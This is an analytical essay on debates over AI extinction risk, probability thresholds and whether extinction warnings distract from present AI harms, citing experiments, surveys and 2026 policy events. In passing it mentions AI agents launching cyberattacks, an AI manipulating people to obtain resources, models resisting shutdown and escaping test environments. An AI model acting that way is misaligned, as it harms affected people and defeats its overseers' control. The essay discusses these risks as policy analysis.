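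The argument from dependence is a good one for the near future, since software that killed the people who run its power stations would soon lose power. But it only counts against extermination, and existential risk is broader. A system that needs people could still try to control them, as farmers control their animals. The chances to intervene also help only if people notice them and can agree to act. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They propose public education and protective software, like the measures against phishing emails. This is probably the weakest step in their case, because phishing still works.

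They also compare the worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because any chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. The wager relies on an infinite harm, which remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. But eight billion deaths is finite, so a low enough probability makes the expected toll small.

Richards and colleagues' comparison with asteroids is more helpful, but it may not support their argument. They point out that society spends relatively little on preventing a large impact because one is so unlikely. But astronomers know this partly because they have searched for near-Earth asteroids and found most of those more than a kilometre wide. Nobody can do a similar survey for AI. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, and object only to making it a global priority alongside pandemics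 and nuclear war.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, one of Baeza-Yates's co-organizers in Stockholm, doubts a different assumption, that AGI would probably become an autonomous agent with its own goals. In her abstract for Digital Futures, she writes that many arguments for catastrophe rest on this assumption, calls it "dubious, at best", and says the real catastrophic risk comes from people's tendency to treat AI systems as agents when they are not. But companies now deliberately build systems that pursue goals over many steps, so the danger no longer depends on whether intelligence produces agency by itself.

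### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that low probability is often the wrong reason to dismiss a risk. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily. Price concludes that those who want to dismiss warnings of extinction carry the heavier burden of proof.

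Baeza-Yates recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI he proposes a much stricter standard, borrowed from commercial aviation, of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. With 8 billion lives at stake, that level of risk still means 800 expected deaths.

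Baeza-Yates accepts this kind of asymmetry in medicine. He writes in the July slides that, for his dyslexia game, a missed case is far worse than a needless visit to a specialist. The same reasoning seems to apply to warnings about AGI.

Price's rule needs a limit, because nobody could prove that a new technology has less than a one-in-10-million chance of ending humanity, so anyone with a vivid imagination could delay any technology. Price limits the rule by telling decision-makers to listen to experts, and many leading researchers are warning about AI. Their warning justifies investigating the risk, but it doesn't settle how much to give up to avoid it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that a perfectly coordinated world could avoid any experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of creating uncontrolled AGI, but he adds that humanity is billions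 of minds with different wills.

### Is loss of control still speculative?

When Baeza-Yates called the pause letter's dangers exaggerated in 2023, loss of control was mostly a subject for thought experiments. According to heise's account of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AI systems have since become better at operating autonomously, and the risk of losing control remains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a section on assessing that risk, next to the one on AI's downstream impact. In *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, Villarreal (2026) writes of AI agents' apparently uncontrollable actions and their readiness to launch cyberattacks on companies, citing an OpenAI incident that affected the AI platform Hugging Face.

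The sceptical experts in Villarreal's article see distraction, marketing and evasion of responsibility behind the panic over such events. Baeza-Yates has similarly said that if people are not in control, it is their own doing. He may be right about the blame, but who is at fault does not change the probability of harm.

Incidents like the one at Hugging Face are a long way from extinction, and how much they should change anyone's estimate depends on what else would have to go wrong. Suppose, again as an invented example, that extinction would take five independent steps, each with a 10% chance. The overall chance is 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths. If the first step is an agent attacking outside systems, and that is now certain to happen, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths. The later steps, such as acquiring resources that people can't take back, have no known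 precedent. But the steps are probably not independent, since a system that can manage the first is more likely to manage the rest. If so, multiplying the separate probabilities gives too low a total.

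## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Someone could accept that AI might cause extinction and still want fewer public warnings about it, because the warnings may use up attention that would otherwise help people whom AI is already harming. This is the distraction claim, and it has four steps:

1. Attention, money and political effort are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them.
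3. Without such talk, that share would go to present harms.
4. The talk therefore makes present harms worse.

Few people dispute that attention is limited, but they mostly disagree about where it would otherwise go. If a donor who pays for research on extinction would otherwise have paid for vaccines, his choice takes nothing from the victims of a faulty welfare program. Talk about one danger of a technology can also make people curious about its other dangers. Richards and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that extinction is improbable, pointed out that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so one subject can crowd out others. But they were worried about subjects outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics.

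Critics often add a separate claim, that extinction warnings advertise the product by implying it is powerful enough to end the world. Either claim could be true without the other. A warning could help sell chatbots without distracting legislators, or it could take up legislators' time while frightening customers away.

### What Baeza-Yates said, and what he signed

Baeza-Yates has stated only fragments of the argument that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms. In 2023 he credited the pause letter with attracting the public's attention, which is closer to the opposite claim. In the September 2026 interview that GDA republished, he treated company marketing and dystopian predictions as separate excesses. He and the other organizers of the Stockholm workshop came closest to the argument when they contrasted AGI hype with "real AI risks".

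Other critics have been more direct. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who write about AI hype, replied to the pause letter within a week, calling it misleading and saying it ignored the real risks. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that people should focus on the harm AI really causes rather than on "end-of-humanity hype". *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an excerpt from their 2025 book *The AI Con*, also challenges the idea of AGI, and the book treats AI marketing as a way to sell products. The Spanish computer scientist Nuria Oliver, in ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), warned against "sensationalistic apocalypticism" and wanted to focus on stopping companies' abusive practices. Her argument about priorities does not depend on the warnings distracting anyone.

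Baeza-Yates criticized the pause letter in print, but he also signed it, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at MIT. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, nearly all early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Baeza-Yates told them in April 2023 that he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. He signed because the main signatories gave the letter "a potential for public impact". He also brought up the Belgian man who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. He seems to have hoped that a letter about future dangers would draw attention to present ones, which could only work if attention spreads from one danger to another.

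Several other signatories had similar reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and said that "doomsday is not upon us". Most of the worries that Struckman and Kupiec collected were about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Almost nobody signed with much hope of a pause. The sample is small and leans towards MIT, and people who disagreed with parts of the letter may have been keener to explain themselves, so we can't infer from it what most of the tens of thousands of signatories believed. But it does show that a signature was poor evidence of caring only about extinction.

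### A test with 10,800 readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research.

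Participants in the three main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that each group's headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be, though not every experiment included every rating.

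The table shows the effects Hoes and Gilardi report for the extinction headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance alone.

| Rating | February | May | June |
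|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the May result (−0.42) supports the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. The May and June effects average about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in June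 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

This experiment is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make readers forget about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about the full claim, because participants can rate every risk highly, while legislators have limited time and those who spend an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on present harms. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, treats the experiment in much the same way, as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle whether the warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented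 harms less visible.

### Laws, searches and grants

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues looked at institutions and judged the distraction claim "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so they are not neutral. Their best example is from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They admit that some trade-offs are real, such as that cleaning bias out of training data may do little to keep a system under control.

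Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis from late 2023, whose author looked for signs of distraction in five places after that spring's appeals:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. On the other hand, three of the four discussions of risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November were on subjects related to extinction.
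- **Google searches.** Interest in critics such as Bender, and in groups that work on present harms, mostly held steady or rose. In a statistical model, most effects of interest in extinction were indistinguishable from zero. For each standard deviation of extra interest in extinction, the model estimated 0.3 standard deviations less interest in copyright and 0.3 more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Actual searches about copyright rose after the warnings.
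- **Followers on Twitter.** Narayanan, Bender and Meredith Whittaker, another critic, all gained followers in a sudden jump around the time of the warnings or just after.
- **Grants.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its 2021 grant had been $0.57 million over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled.
- **Environmentalism.** Climate change might have drawn attention from air pollution in the same way, but the author found no clear answer.

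The author, who works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about extinction, called each kind of evidence weak on its own. The search model surely omits some causes, and foundations can take months to change their priorities. A more basic difficulty is that ChatGPT made every AI topic more popular, so critics could have gained followers overall while still losing some potential followers to the warnings. The author ended by doubting that the debate was worth having, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That is mostly right, though they could still disagree about whether a public campaign helps.

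More recent evidence doesn't suggest that extinction has displaced experts' other concerns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. However, the five-year horizon probably favours nearer dangers.

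The distraction claim looks most plausible when applied to money. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship program placed a specialist in the office of a US senator who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms. Ten American foundations also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms in November 2023.

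Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They accept that work on near and distant dangers could in theory support each other, but they think this fails when people multiply a tiny probability of extinction by countless future lives, because no present harm can then matter as much. This is a fair objection to that calculation, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely within decades and can make the case by counting only people now alive.

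### Do the warnings sell AI?

Companies use the promise of AGI to market themselves, but there is little evidence that warnings of extinction help sell anything. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how OpenAI and others revived the term "AGI" in the 2010s, and how it later became "central to their marketing efforts". Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the extinction warnings and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. They add that frightening the public would be risky for a company because it invites regulation, and that industries such as tobacco have usually played down their dangers.

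Loi and colleagues make a subtler version of the marketing claim. They argue that a company loses nothing now by warning about the distant future, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, the warning makes the company look responsible. This may well explain why some executives would rather talk about superintelligence than their chatbot's effect on teenagers, though a warning that serves their interests can still be true. It is a weaker explanation for the warnings of academics such as Bengio and Russell, or of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

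### AGI as a goal for research

A narrower complaint is that pursuing AGI makes it harder for the field to choose good research goals, as Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Researchers use the term for different things and so seem to agree when they don't. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to press reports the paper cites. Vague goals also make bad experiments easier, because almost any result can count as progress.

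They also complain that pursuing AGI favours the few companies with enormous computers and excludes other disciplines and the people the systems will affect. They want many specific goals and more people involved in choosing them. Much of this matches Baeza-Yates's criticism of gamed tests.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote a position paper, which gives arguments and examples but does not measure how much good research the pursuit of AGI has displaced. They admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the problems. The mathematical proofs of October 2026 are evidence against their position, because a company whose goal is AGI produced some of them, though nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Their complaint is mainly about the ambition to build AGI, which many people who warn of extinction would like to stop.

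### Action on present harms in 2026

By 2026 governments were acting on several of the harms Baeza-Yates lists, while warnings about superintelligence remained prominent. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Florida had sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). The eight allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. An EU ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of people took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

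The record is mixed, because the amendment that introduced the EU ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

These events refute the strongest version of the distraction claim, that talk of extinction prevents people from attending to anything else. But they don't show what would have happened without the warnings. Perhaps twenty states would have sued, or the EU would have kept to its original dates. Or the warnings may have made AI a more prominent political issue, and the attorneys general more eager to act. Better evidence could come from comparing similar legislatures that heard different amounts about extinction, or from counting the hours of hearings on extinction and on present harms before and after 2023.

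### Shared remedies and a halt to training

Baeza-Yates wants laws that deal with harm whatever technology causes it. When Graells-Garrido asked him what he would tell Chile's president, he advised against copying the EU and favoured separate rules for each sector, such as health or education, that cover all software. In 2023 he had asked whether governments would otherwise need separate laws for blockchain, quantum computing and every later invention, all consistent with one another. He also told Martínez and Gutiérrez that it is a fallacy to say regulation hurts innovation, because good regulation produces the best innovation and prevents the bad kind. He isn't entirely consistent, since in the same interview he recommended studying China's generative AI rules for ideas to copy, and those rules target a technology.

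Sector rules would suit most present harms, because a health regulator, for example, understands the harm a missed diagnosis can do. They are less suited to a powerful model that a company is still testing, because it doesn't belong to any sector yet. If such a model broke into other companies' computers, neither the health regulator nor the education regulator would be responsible. But Baeza-Yates's broader principle, to regulate the problem and not the technology, would also allow a rule against such break-ins.

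Several of his remedies would help with both present harms and extinction risk. He wants evaluation before release, an analysis of cybersecurity and a way for users to complain. An outside auditor with access to a new model could test whether it encourages a suicidal user and whether it resists being shut down, but an auditor with only a week would have to choose between the two tests. Incident reporting involves less of a trade-off, since one public register could record both wrongful debts and escapes from test environments.

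Liability, which Baeza-Yates also wants, is more useful against present harms than against extinction. It works well when a victim can sue and the company can pay. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter it from risking a disaster that kills millions. People who fear extinction therefore need rules that apply before the damage happens.

The difference between the two concerns is clearest in the case of a halt to training. A halt would leave every existing chatbot and welfare program running, so it would do little for the people already harmed. Whether a halt is justified depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, and the signatories of the pause letter disagreed about that. Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was the wrong request. James Koppel, a software engineer who signed the same letter, told them that even a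 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.
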